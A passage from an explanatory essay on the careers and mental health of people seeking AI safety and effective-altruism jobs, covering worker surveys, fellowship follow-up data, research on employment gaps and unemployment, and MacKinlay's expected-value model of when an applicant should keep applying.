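Self-doubt was even more common. According to the same automatic summary, 83% of interviewees (which would be 30 of 36) had at least sometimes felt low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure. The organiser said many of the interviews "had a tinge of sadness to them".

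The organiser did not publish separate results for the 20 people trying to enter the field and the 17 already in it. That comparison would be more informative about rejection than anything else in the survey. The lonely respondents could be mostly applicants, or mostly employees whose colleagues live on another continent. The survey also had no question about how many times an employer or programme had rejected the respondent.

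### People who already have the jobs

In an interview for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez, 2026), Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, described a survey of people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes popular in effective altruism. Each question drew between 60 and 110 answers, typically about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

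Greenberg's team gave respondents a list of psychological difficulties and asked which ones they had experienced in their work. The median respondent ticked six. The most common was trouble switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), which is the fear of not being good enough and having got in by mistake. Burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%) came next. Loneliness (32%) and depression or hopelessness (29%) were less common. Just over half thought such problems hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

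Few people appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Greenberg concluded that the work is hard on most people but does not make them ill. With 80 respondents, the margin of error on a figure like 59% is about 11 points either way, assuming a random sample. People who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about psychological challenges, or they may be too tired to answer it.

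These figures don't apply to rejected applicants, because everyone who answered as a worker had found a way in, and Greenberg's team asked about the strain of the work. Someone who spent a year applying and then returned to software engineering isn't in the sample. The results also can't serve as a lower limit on how bad rejected applicants feel, because they don't necessarily feel worse than workers. Employees have stresses that applicants don't, such as deadlines and responsibility for projects they believe are vital, and some people who give up feel better, as Möhn did.

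A high rate of burnout among applicants wouldn't prove that rejection caused it, because people who are already anxious might apply differently or interview badly, and so get rejected more often. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to measure the same people before they apply and again after the decision, and compare those who just got in with those who just missed out. Nobody appears to have done this, but the 63 people on the waiting list for MATS's summer 2026 cohort and the fellows ranked slightly above them would be a reasonable place to start.

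In the survey, sixty per cent of people who had been hired still felt like imposters, so getting a job evidently doesn't cure self-doubt, and an applicant's self-doubt need not come from rejection. Rodriguez told Greenberg there was a striking pattern of people saying their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that the questionnaire had no option for saying that the work had improved their mental health. If doing something about a frightening problem is what helps, rejected applicants miss out on that relief. But these are the recollections of people who did get to start, and having a salary may also have made them feel better.

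Surveys of EA as a whole don't fill the gap. The *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* cover 352 responses, but the survey focused on members who struggle with their mental health, so it can't show how common such problems are. Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026) is broader, an anonymous questionnaire for any adult who engages with EA, whether they are thriving or struggling. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programmes for EAs, invited responses in February and promised to publish community-wide results on the EA Forum before the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so as of early December. Unless the questionnaire covers job searches, the results will have the same limitation as Greenberg's.

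### What therapists have observed

Few people besides therapists hear in detail about rejection from those who never write about it. *The Cost of Rejection*, published in October 2021, draws on the practice of Daystar Eld, a therapist who had by then worked with the EA and rationalist communities for more than two years. (Rationalists are the people around LessWrong who try to reason more accurately, and they overlap a lot with EA.) Some of the clients whose experiences informed the piece commented on drafts.

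Eld's main observation is that rejection hurts more when it comes from an employer whose work a person considers high-impact, and even more when that employer belongs to their own community. Applicants often admire the people they apply to and may have needed courage to apply, so a rejection can feel like a verdict from the people whose judgement they respect most. It's also easier to shrug off a rejection from one of a hundred possible workplaces than from one of five. Grant rejections can hurt more because funders publish what they have supported, and a rejected applicant can look through the list and conclude that everyone funded is better.

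Eld acknowledged that many careers involve constant rejection, but few are presented as a way to help save the world. Some clients had burnt out of EA or felt unable to remain part of it because they believed they weren't good enough. Other people respond to rejection by trying harder, and Eld warned readers who do so not to assume that everyone reacts the same way. The written accounts fit this variation fairly well. Chapman carried on through about 50 rejections without much distress, while some of the people who replied to the 2019 applicant became severely depressed after far fewer.

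Eld's account is informed clinical judgement rather than measurement. Therapists meet people who have sought help, and Eld gave no figures for how many clients had this problem. Eld also could not see how the same clients would have reacted to rejection by an ordinary company. Researchers could study this by asking people who applied both inside and outside the field, of whom there must be hundreds, how each rejection affected them.

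Another psychotherapist, who treats people in AI safety, has published six short case descriptions, with details changed to protect the clients' identities. Only one is about looking for work. A recent graduate who had done research on transformers, the design behind modern language models, found everyone in the field so talented that it was hard even to try. He eventually applied to several organisations, and all of them rejected him. He had bills to pay, so he took a job elsewhere, which made him sad. In this case the strain began well before the first rejection, so a survey only about rejections would miss part of it.

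The other five cases involve fear of catastrophe, a feeling that ordinary life has become pointless, isolation from friends and family, overwork, and confusion when respected scientists dismiss the danger. The therapists Rodriguez consulted for the 80,000 Hours interview, who mostly treat people working on existential risks, described similar problems. Their patients often live in a permanent low-level state of emergency, and after some time in the field they may swing between working frantically and collapsing. These therapists see this as a consequence of taking the risks seriously, but the source of the strain in the field is disputed.

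### Insecure work or fear of catastrophe

The disagreement broke out openly in 2026 under an EA Forum post about Greenberg's figures. The post's author thought that working to prevent a disaster was stressful in itself, especially when much of the world seemed determined to bring the disaster about. Zsolt Kelly-Bene replied that this was surely part of the story, but that it was also a flattering one. A duller possibility was that AI safety had recreated a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. He compared Greenberg's results with figures for PhD students and postdocs, who are researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate:

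| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off | 68% | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% of PhD students had them frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% of postdocs had symptoms of a disorder; 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% | 26.5% of postdocs; 24% of PhD students |
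| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45%, including cutting back | 51% of postdocs, because of mental health concerns related to work |

The academic figures come from several separate studies, which Kelly-Bene found with the help of GPT, and the questions rarely match. It takes much less anxiety to tick "anxiety or worry" on a list than to have the symptoms of an anxiety disorder, so the table can't show that people in AI safety are more anxious than postdocs. The question about thoughts of leaving was narrower for postdocs, but their figure was still higher. At most, one can conclude that Greenberg's respondents don't look obviously worse off than young academics.

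Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same table. They argued that academia is widely known to be bad for people's mental health, with its low pay, surplus of PhDs and little job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers are just as anxious and lonely as academics, the commenter reasoned, something else must be contributing, and the threat of catastrophe is the obvious candidate.

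That argument works only if jobs in AI safety are more secure, and Kelly-Bene doubts that they are. By one estimate, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, though this probably misses a few thousand people at organisations that don't describe themselves that way. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026 alone, plus about 300 on other fellowships. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a fellowship lasts months and a job may last years. If every research fellowship were full-time for three months, about 560 research fellows would be at work at any moment. That would be roughly one for every two of the 1,100 staff, or a much smaller share of the workforce if the estimate does miss a few thousand people.

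Temporary work is a substantial part of the field and is concentrated among newcomers. In one respect they are less secure than postdocs, because many fellowships end after three months and fellows then have to apply again, whereas postdoc contracts usually run for a year or more. But some fellowships pay well, so this comparison doesn't extend to pay. Evidence on where fellows go next is also relevant and belongs with the follow-up data on careers.

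Wise, Low and Darnell (2025), in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, reported that most respondents to the 2022 EA Survey said EA had a neutral or good effect on their mental health. People newer to EA, younger people and students reported slightly larger benefits than others. A colleague of theirs found no significant difference between people focused on near-term causes, such as global poverty, and those focused on the long-term future. If fear of catastrophe were the main cause of strain, people focused on long-term risks should be in worse shape.

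This is moderate evidence against the catastrophe explanation. The survey asked about involvement in EA in general, and many respondents who worry about the long-term future don't work on it. Wise and colleagues acknowledged that people whom EA had harmed were more likely to have left before they could answer. They also suggested that things might have changed since the survey, as concern about existential risk has grown. AI has advanced a great deal since 2022, and someone who found the risk abstract then could easily find it frightening now. Wise and colleagues knew of no comparison between the mental health of people in EA and that of similar people outside it.

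Greenberg's list allows another rough check. Only 22% of his respondents selected fear of death, their own or other people's, and about 9% mentioned it when describing their difficulties in their own words. Trouble switching off was three times as common. But 56% reported guilt, and one person wrote that because the need in the world is effectively unlimited, no amount of work feels like enough. A postdoc in chemistry may work just as late but is less likely to think that lives depend on it. Animal welfare workers could have made the same comment about unlimited need, though, so this kind of guilt seems to come from high moral stakes in general, including the end of the world.

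Living in a small professional world may also contribute to burnout. A participant in the Generator Residency, a summer programme in Berkeley, burned out quickly and went back to a more conventional career, according to a fellow resident. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The person already had trouble separating work from private life, and colleagues, housemates and friends all talked about AI.

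Kelly-Bene's explanation has been tested even less directly, because nobody has published mental health results by type of contract. If insecurity is the main cause, people on short fellowships and people still searching should be doing worse than permanent staff who think about the same risks all day. The Australian and New Zealand data could provide a first test, since the organiser knows which of the 37 had jobs. The published results allow only a weaker one. Governance respondents reported more trouble with jobs and money than technical respondents, but the two groups reported loneliness about equally often. This is only slight evidence against his explanation, because the groups are tiny and loneliness is not the best measure of financial strain.

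For people who are still applying, insecurity seems to explain the distress better than fear of human extinction does. The 19 job seekers interviewed in 2023 complained about opaque hiring, missing feedback, visas and money, and many of them wanted to work on problems that don't threaten everyone's survival. The 2019 applicant and the people who replied were also mostly looking for general EA jobs, and some were as distressed as anyone in AI safety.

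A belief in catastrophic risk can still make the insecurity worse. Another commenter on the 2026 post argued that people change careers and work hard because they believe AI safety matters enormously, and that the same belief makes them anxious. It presumably also leads some of them to leave a stable job for an uncertain search, or to apply for a tenth job when they would have given up on any other kind of work after five. If Eld is right, it also makes each rejection hurt more.

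## What follow-up data and studies of other professions show about lost career capital

Follow-up data from AI safety programmes cover people who were admitted, and show how secure the career is for those who do well in it. The best evidence about everyone else comes from outside the field, where economists have sent employers thousands of fictitious CVs and psychologists have tracked people as they moved into and out of work.

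### After a fellowship

Thirty-six MATS fellows did a four-month extension of the fellowship from April to July 2024, and 18 of them took part in a follow-up about five months after it ended. Three of the 18 (17%) had no paid position of any kind, 11 were working full-time on AI safety, and four were doing some related work.

These people had already passed several rounds of selection. To join the extension after getting into MATS, they needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, generally from one of two EA-aligned grantmakers. Fourteen of the 50 applicants didn't get in. The results therefore don't cover people who never got a fellowship. Those people might do worse because they lack the credential, or better because many of them never left their old jobs.

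The 17% is also very rough. With only 18 people, chance alone would allow a true rate of anywhere from about 6% to 39%. Half the cohort didn't take part, so the unemployment rate for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 8%, if all the missing fellows had work, to 58%, if none did.

Of the others, six were independent researchers and four were in PhD programmes, so more than half had no permanent job. About three had found work at established organisations. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do this and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a company, though not in safety. This fits Kelly-Bene's picture of a field where much of the work is insecure, even near the top.

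MATS said the unemployment was partly a failure to prepare people for leaving the program. It blamed weak backup plans, skill gaps and the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, as well as a shortage of safety jobs. It has since started funding the extension itself, and about 75% of fellows continue into it, according to its summer 2026 announcement. Those fellows no longer have to apply for a grant to continue, but they still need to find a job when the extension ends.

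According to the same announcement, about 80% of all MATS alumni work directly in AI safety. In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, at least 90% of respondents in most cohorts reported a link to an AI safety organisation, although the text beside the results table gives a range of 50% to over 80%. The 123 respondents chose to take part, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound.

The survey is more useful on what people gain from a fellowship. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Alumni mentioned the last three more than twice as often in total as skills, and those three are much harder to get alone. If alumni are right about what helped them, most of the career capital that rejected applicants miss out on is other people's confidence in them.

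### Going round again

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 alumni of nine programmes. Of these, 21.5% had done more than one fellowship; 80 had done another one before and 72 (11.1%) did another one afterwards. About 20% of ERA fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS fellows. The real figures are probably higher, since the dataset includes current participants who haven't had time to do another.

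The analysis calls repeat placements inefficient, but a commenter compared them to the several internships students do before they graduate, which seems fair in many cases. Other fellows may take a second placement because they haven't found a job and the placement pays. These cases look the same on a CV, so someone would have to ask the fellows whether they had been applying for jobs at the time.

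The same project's preliminary estimate is that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. It is based on quick, partly subjective coding of LinkedIn profiles, which cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. Another commenter pointed out that the dataset has 218 MATS profiles while MATS claims 446 alumni, and suspected that people who leave the field stop listing the fellowship. If so, alumni whose AI safety careers didn't work out are more common in the missing half.

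MATS's data on people who apply again is the closest thing to a follow-up of rejected applicants. Returning applicants were more successful overall, and they also did better in the last stage of the summer 2026 selection, where mentors ranked 25.9% of them, compared with 14.6% of first-time applicants. So a previous rejection doesn't seem to count heavily against people who reapply. But returning applicants include former fellows, who make up about 10% of each MATS cohort according to the first commenter, so some of the advantage may come from people MATS had never rejected.

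### How employers read a gap

Someone whose search for AI safety work fails may return to the ordinary job market with a year-long gap in their CV. Economists study how much such gaps matter by sending employers fictitious applications and assigning the gaps at random. Any systematic difference in the replies must then come from the gap itself, not from other traits of people who tend to have gaps.

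Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent 12,054 CVs to 3,040 job adverts in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. About a quarter of the applicants had a job, and the rest had been out of work for one to 36 months. The share who got an interview request fell from about 7% after one month out of work to about 4% after eight, and then stayed flat. At those rates, an applicant needs about 14 applications for each interview request after one month and about 25 after eight. Oddly, applicants with a job got fewer requests than those who had just lost one.

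*Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed*, by Farber, Silverman and von Wachter, found that the length of unemployment made no difference to how many employers called back experienced, college-educated women seeking administrative support jobs. Taking an interim job did reduce callbacks.

Age seemed a likely explanation, because the applicants in the 2013 experiment were only 27 on average. The same three economists and Chris Herbst tested this in *Whom Do Employers Want?* (2019), using applicants of many ages, but could not explain the disagreement. People who had been out of work for a full year got fewer callbacks, but among shorter gaps, the length still didn't matter.

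*Unemployment, Inactivity, and Hiring Chances* (D'hert, Baert and Lippens, 2024) gives the best current estimate by pooling these experiments with others, for a total of nearly 67,000 fictitious applications from seven countries. People who had been out of work for up to six months did at least as well as employed applicants, probably because they could start immediately. After 13 to 18 months they got about 21% fewer positive replies, and after 19 to 36 months about 27% fewer. Both figures are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%. The study has since appeared in a journal, and Ghent University's *Unemployment, inactivity, and hiring chances* (2026) again puts the start of the penalty at about twelve months.

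The pooled estimate implies that an applicant who quits in July with enough money for ten months will run out before employers start to hold the gap against them. Kroft and colleagues' results suggest that most of the drop in callbacks happens by March. In either case, going from a short gap to a two-year one seems to reduce callbacks by less than half, which is unpleasant but manageable for anyone who can apply widely.

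It's harder to say how far this applies to a software engineer or a policy analyst. Kroft and colleagues studied sales, customer service and clerical jobs, and the few studies of skilled work disagree. In Sweden, Eriksson and Rooth sent 8,466 applications and found that long unemployment hurt applicants' chances only for low- and medium-skilled jobs. One explanation from D'hert and colleagues is that employers already learn a lot about candidates for skilled work from their education. But they also cite a study by Bonoli in which long unemployment caused less concern in sectors with lower requirements.

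How employers judge a gap also depends on what the person did during it. Ghent University's *Not a Lucky Break?* (2026) reports that employers see candidates who took a break for training as highly skilled and motivated. Longer breaks generally reduce hiring prospects, but training breaks are an exception. Employers are harshest on people who had given up looking for work.

This is good news for someone who spends a year building machine-learning skills, provided employers outside the field recognise the year as training. They should readily count a bootcamp and a published paper, but it's less clear that they would give the same credit for a course on AI catastrophe and six months of networking. People who search in the evenings have no gap to explain. The closest match to the applicants in the experiments is someone who searches full time and has nothing to list for the period.

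The harm may also fade once a person finds work. Field experiments on past unemployment, where the applicant has since had a job, found no effect on callbacks. Laboratory studies found an effect, but D'hert and colleagues suspect that the participants had guessed what the researchers were testing. Some jobs may not help, though, given what Farber and colleagues found about interim work. A programmer who goes back to programming is probably safer than one who takes an unrelated job while waiting for the next round of fellowships.

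None of these experiments involved AI safety employers, who have less reason to mind employment gaps. Kroft and colleagues found that gaps hurt applicants more where jobs were plentiful, which makes sense if employers take a long search as a sign that others rejected the person for good reason. The pooled data support this only weakly, because the pattern disappears without the outliers. But the reasoning applies well to AI safety, because a year of failed applications is weak evidence against any one applicant where a programme rejects 94% of them.

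### Unemployment and distress

Research on unemployment has done more than the surveys of applicants to separate cause from effect. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health*, combined 237 cross-sectional and 87 longitudinal studies. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of employed people. The difference in mental health between the two groups was about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

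In the important studies, which followed people over time, distress rose when people lost a job and fell when they found another. Studies of factory closures support this, and they are especially useful because a closure puts people out of work regardless of their mental health. Distress also hurt people's job prospects, but this effect was weaker.

Newer work makes the harm look smaller. *Unemployment and health* (Picchio, 2023) found a negative but fairly small average effect on overall health, and a smaller one in studies that addressed causality. The effect was strongest for psychological health, and long spells of unemployment did more harm than short ones. The two reviews don't really conflict, since Paul and Moser looked only at mental health. But their 34% is best read as a description of unemployed people, since it doesn't show how much of their distress unemployment caused.

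Both reviews are relevant to someone who quits a job to search full time, with two caveats. Many of the people studied were laid off, whereas career changers usually chose to leave and may have planned for it. Paul and Moser also found less distress among white-collar workers than among blue-collar ones. But a person who meant to be out of work for three months and is still searching after fifteen has lost control of the plan, and long unemployment does the most harm.

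Very little of the research covers people who search for work while employed. They keep their income, daily routine and colleagues, so any distress they feel has to come from the rejections themselves or from overwork. Someone doing unpaid machine-learning research is between the employed and the unemployed, because a good project with a mentor can supply structure and a sense of purpose but not an income.

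If finding a job relieves distress in general, a rejected applicant may not need an AI safety job to feel better. Möhn, for example, felt relief on returning to software. Waiting for an AI safety job could then prolong distress that another job would reduce, although the therapists' clients show that an ordinary job doesn't always cure the disappointment.

### The price of a long apprenticeship

Some people who get in find only one temporary post after another. Biomedical science has worked this way for decades. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Training on Early Careers in Biomedicine* (Kahn and Ginther, 2017) compares scientists who did a postdoc with those who went straight into other work, using a long-running US survey of people with doctorates. Former postdocs gave up about a fifth of their potential earnings over the first 15 years after the doctorate, or very roughly three years' pay.

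Low pay during the postdoc accounts for only part of this. Former postdocs also earned less afterwards, because employers outside universities didn't pay extra for the training and the scientists had fallen behind colleagues who started earlier. Most had done a postdoc in the hope of a permanent academic post, which most biomedical PhDs never get. The comparison is observational, and people who choose a postdoc may care less about money, so some of the gap might have existed anyway.

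One AI safety fellowship costs far less than this. MATS pays $15,000 for 12 weeks, equivalent to $65,000 a year, and covers housing and meals. That is probably less than an experienced engineer earns in San Francisco, but three months of lower pay does little harm to a career. The comparison with postdocs is more worrying for someone who spends three or four years moving between fellowships, grants and unpaid projects.

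How much they lose then depends on whether other employers want what they have learned. Plenty of companies pay for machine-learning engineering, and the MATS fellow who took a non-safety job at a frontier lab shows that the skills transfer, even if the fellow would have preferred a different job. Fewer employers want specialised knowledge of AI governance. The Canadian developer who retrained in policy and got no interviews looks more like a postdoc whose next employer doesn't value the training, except that postdocs draw a salary while they wait. Kahn and Ginther's result hardly matters for someone who keeps their old job and applies in the evenings.

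### Why people persist

Classical music, like AI safety, has too few jobs, and Shoshana Dobrow and her colleagues studied why people pursue it for years despite the poor odds and potentially high costs. They followed about 450 young musicians, first surveyed as teenagers at elite summer programmes, and measured how strongly each felt a calling, a consuming passion for music that gave their life meaning.

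In *Follow Your Heart or Your Head?* (2015), Dobrow Riza and Heller reported on 11 years of data from the musicians. Those who felt a stronger calling as teenagers were more likely to become professional musicians. They also rated their own ability more highly, whether or not more objective signs such as awards supported this. These self-ratings helped explain who pursued music as a career, much more than actual ability did.

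In *Listen to Your Heart?*, Dobrow and Tosti-Kharas (2012) asked the musicians whether they would follow a trusted teacher's advice not to pursue a professional career. Musicians with a stronger calling were less willing to. A second study, of business students, found a similar pattern. The question was hypothetical, and some people who say they would ignore their teacher might well listen in practice. Ignoring advice isn't always a mistake either, since Chapman eventually got a job at MATS after fifty rejections.

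A strong belief in the mission could have the same effect on people in AI safety. Full-time searchers have the most to lose, because each extra round uses up savings and lengthens the gap in their employment, while people with jobs can keep trying for longer. People building machine-learning skills also lose less by persisting than the musicians did, because their skills are more useful to employers outside the field than musical training is.

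But the accounts of AI safety job searches don't closely match the musicians' story. The 2019 applicant heard mostly encouragement, so had little discouraging advice to ignore.

The comparison with musicians fits Möhn even less well, because he kept going out of duty despite his doubts. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone still has their main reason to continue when the search makes them miserable, whereas a musician who stops enjoying music does not. Dobrow and her colleagues didn't study that kind of motivation, which could make people persist for even longer.

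## A mathematical model of when to keep applying

A strong sense of mission may lead people to keep applying for too long. How long is too long depends on their odds of success, what they would lose by applying for another month, and the value of the job. In 2025, Dan MacKinlay published a model that combines these in one formula, having started the calculations for his own career. He calls it a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and he didn't fit it to data on real applicants. It is mainly useful for finding out which guesses affect the answer.

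### One applicant's bet

MacKinlay considers someone who leaves a job to search full time and returns to it if the money runs out. Six quantities decide what the search is worth:

| Symbol | Meaning | Alice | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Burn rate, the cost of a year of searching | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| λ | Openings a year that the person applies for | 24 | 24 |
| p | Chance that one application leads to an offer | unknown | unknown |
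| Δu | Yearly gain from the new job | about $22,000 | $30,000 |
| ρ | Discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains lose value | 1/3 | 0.1 or 1/3 |
| T | Runway, in years | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Alice is MacKinlay's own example. The numbers in the second example are invented, and they are not his.

The yearly gain combines money and impact. MacKinlay measures impact by the size of the donation that would do as much good, so a job with a lower salary can still be a gain. This only works if a person can compare the good done by the job with the good done by donations. One reader, who donated exclusively to animal charities and was thinking of moving into AI safety, pointed out that the move would trade good in one cause for good in another. MacKinlay agreed that he had sidestepped the problem.

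Offers arrive at random, at an average rate of λp a year. With 24 applications a year and a 5% chance for each, that is 1.2 offers a year. The chance that the person is still searching after t years is e^(−λpt), and discounting shrinks a dollar spent at that point to e^(−ρt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the runway gives the expected length of the search, with later months counting for less:

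D = (1 − e^(−(ρ+λp)T)) / (ρ+λp)

The expected cost of the search is therefore c × D. On the other side, a job that brings an extra Δu every year is worth Δu/ρ on the day it starts. While the search lasts, the person wins that prize at a rate of λp a year, so the expected gain is (λpΔu/ρ) × D. Subtracting the cost gives the expected value:

EV = [(1 − e^(−(ρ+λp)T)) / (ρ+λp)] × (λpΔu/ρ − c)

The first part is always positive, so only the second part decides whether the search is a good bet. It equals zero at the break-even chance:

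p* = cρ / (λΔu)

In the second example, the expected gain from a six-month search for a person with a 5% chance of success per application is about $110,000 at a discount rate of 0.1 and about $17,000 at a rate of 1/3.

The runway doesn't appear in the break-even formula because each month of searching has the same cost and the same chance of an offer, p. A longer runway therefore increases the expected gain from a search worth starting and the expected loss from one that isn't. Someone who was right to start is also right to continue until the money runs out, however many rejections they get. This conclusion depends on p staying constant, which is the least realistic part of the model.

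### Alice's numbers

Alice is a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. By MacKinlay's figures, she donates $18,000 a year, so she earns around $180,000. The AI safety job she wants would leave her $78,000 a year worse off, counting a $60,000 pay cut and the lost donations. A six-month search costs her $25,000. If she thinks the job would do as much good as donating $100,000 a year, a value that roughly reproduces MacKinlay's results for the whole field, her yearly gain from taking it is $22,000.

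Her break-even chance is then about 3.2% per application. At those odds, she has a 32% chance of an offer within six months. She would search for five months on average, or just under three if she succeeds. This supports MacKinlay's main point about her, that a search can be worth trying even though it will probably fail.

But Alice's burn rate of $50,000 a year looks far too low. MacKinlay defines burn rate to include forgone pay, and she gives up a salary of about $180,000, so the $50,000 can hardly cover more than her living costs. At a burn rate of $180,000, her break-even chance rises to 11.4% per application. She would then need about a 74% chance of getting a job within six months, so a search that will probably fail would no longer be worthwhile for her.

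A low burn rate matters just as much as a high one. Someone who keeps their job and applies in the evenings might value the lost free time at $6,000 a year and manage only 12 applications. With the other numbers from the second example and a discount rate of 1/3, they break even at 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for someone searching full time.

Twenty-four openings a year seems about right for a determined applicant. Chapman reviewed nearly 120 opportunities in 2024, according to *Update From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, but the 21 applications he made are the better guide to λ.

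### Short timelines

MacKinlay suggests setting the discount rate to one divided by the number of years a person expects before AI transforms the world. The rate is 0.1 for someone who expects ten years and 1/3 for someone who expects three. In the second example, the break-even chance is 0.83% for the person with ten years and 2.8% for the person with three. Even at 2.8%, a six-month search fails about 72% of the time.

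Short timelines raise the chance of success needed to justify a search, because the reward lasts for less time while the applicant gives up just as much to search. Someone who expects only three useful years in a new job should therefore want better odds of getting it before leaving an old one. This counts against treating short timelines as an obvious reason to quit and start applying.

Short timelines could also make each year of work more valuable, because fewer years remain. This would offset some or all of the rise in the break-even chance. The yearly gain in the example would have to rise from $30,000 to $100,000 to bring that chance back down to 0.83%. A gain that large is more plausible for someone who is useful from the first week than for someone who needs a year to learn the subject.

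Estimates of what a year of AI safety work is worth vary so much that they can outweigh everything else in the formula. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing a career, puts the value at the equivalent of donating a few million dollars a year. With a yearly gain of $3 million, the break-even chance at the higher discount rate is about one in 3,600, so almost any search looks worthwhile. The student warned that the estimate is very sensitive to unknown inputs. The estimate is also for adding one more person to the work, whereas an applicant who gets an existing job usually takes it from somebody else.

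MacKinlay's discount rate also has to account for the chance that the job ends, a risk that may matter more than timelines in this field. If the job in the second example is a one-year contract with nothing after it, the break-even chance is about 9% for the person with long timelines and 10% for the person with short ones. A contract that leads to other work is worth more, but someone who quits a permanent job for the chance of a short fellowship needs much better odds than the basic formula gives.

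Real odds for ordinary jobs are often worse than any of these thresholds. In the three applicant pools whose size Chapman learned, an average applicant's chances were between 0.3% and 0.8%. In the second example, a full-time search for such jobs loses money even with a ten-year horizon. Few applicants are exactly average, and Chapman's chance in one of those pools was about one in 20 once he had reached the work test. Applicants need to know how their own odds compare with the average, which they learn mostly by applying.

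### How rejections should change the estimate

Suppose an applicant thinks they are equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 10% chance of success per application, or a weak one, with a 1% chance. They would initially estimate their chance per application at 5.5%. Each rejection lowers that estimate slightly, because a weak candidate is a little more likely to be rejected (99%) than a strong one (90%). A strong candidate has a 12% chance of being rejected 20 times in a row, and a weak one has an 82% chance. After 20 rejections, the applicant should therefore put the probability that they are strong at about 13%, and their chance per application at about 2.2%.

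| Rejections so far | Probability of being a strong candidate | Chance for the next application |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 38% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 19% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% |
| 40 | 2% | 1.2% |

In both versions of the second example, searching is worthwhile at the start. After 20 rejections, the person with a ten-year horizon needs only 0.83% and should carry on, while the person with a three-year horizon needs 2.8% and should have stopped after the fifteenth.

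In this model, comparing the current estimate with the break-even chance works as a rule for when to stop, because more rejections can only lower the estimate and an offer ends the search. Once the estimate is below the break-even chance, there is no point in applying again just to learn something, since a rejection would only confirm the decision to stop.

The person with long timelines never stops in this example, even after hundreds of rejections, because their estimated chance cannot fall below the 1% assumed for a weak candidate. Someone who allowed for a third possibility, that their chance is close to zero, would eventually stop. The Canadian developer who got no interviews, for example, could reasonably have concluded that employers always screened out applicants without policy experience.

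A count of rejections also leaves out how far each application got. Several of the 2019 applicant's rejections came at the last stage, which a weak candidate would rarely reach. In MATS's summer 2026 selection, 24% of the people invited to a work test or interview got an offer, about four times the rate for all applicants. Someone who keeps reaching these stages has good reason to raise their estimate of their chances, even if every application ends in rejection.

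### How many applicants the field needs

MacKinlay then turns from Alice to the field as a whole. Suppose employers have N jobs to fill in a year, K people apply, and employers hire the N best. One more applicant might be better than the weakest person who would otherwise be hired, which would raise the total impact of the people hired. But the number of jobs is fixed, so one more applicant also means one more failed search. The number of applicants is best when the expected benefit of adding another has fallen to the level of the harm from another failed search.

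How quickly the benefit falls depends on how unequal talent is. MacKinlay compares two distributions. In an exponential distribution, some people are several times better than average, but hardly anyone is 50 times better. Another applicant then adds roughly the average impact multiplied by N/K, so doubling the pool halves the benefit. In a Fréchet distribution, a few people can have far more impact than everyone else, and the next applicant might be one of them. With a shape parameter of 2, which makes talent very unequal, doubling the pool reduces the benefit by only about 29%.

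With 24 jobs, an average impact of $100,000 a year and Alice's donations as the cost of failure, the best pool is about 870 people under the exponential distribution and about 11,600 in MacKinlay's very unequal example (around 30,000 in an earlier draft). He acknowledges that nobody has measured which kind of distribution is closer to the truth, so career advisers can't use the model to decide whether to encourage more applicants or fewer.

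It's not clear how crowded the field is now. The two optimums work out at roughly 36 and 480 people per job. An employer who receives 170 applications can't tell from that number where the field stands, because many of the applicants apply elsewhere too. If each makes 20 applications a year, there are eight or nine people per job, which is below both optimums, but if each makes two, there are 85, which is between them. Employers would have to compare their lists of applicants to find out.

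Talent also affects what Alice can achieve. If she gets the job, her contribution is the difference between her work and that of the person she displaces. At MATS's summer 2026 acceptance rate, if talent followed an exponential distribution and MATS always picked the best applicants, the average person with an offer would be nearly four times as good as the average applicant. But on average, that person would add only one average applicant's worth of impact beyond what the runner-up would have achieved. So about three-quarters of their apparent impact would have happened anyway.

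When talent is very unequal, displacement reduces a successful applicant's impact less. With a shape of 2, they can claim about half of their apparent impact, and that amount grows with the pool, because beating thousands of people is a sign of being exceptional. A crowded field can therefore be more attractive to someone who cares about impact, if they believe that exceptional people exist and that they may be one, though the same belief would also attract many people who aren't exceptional.

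### Private and social stopping points

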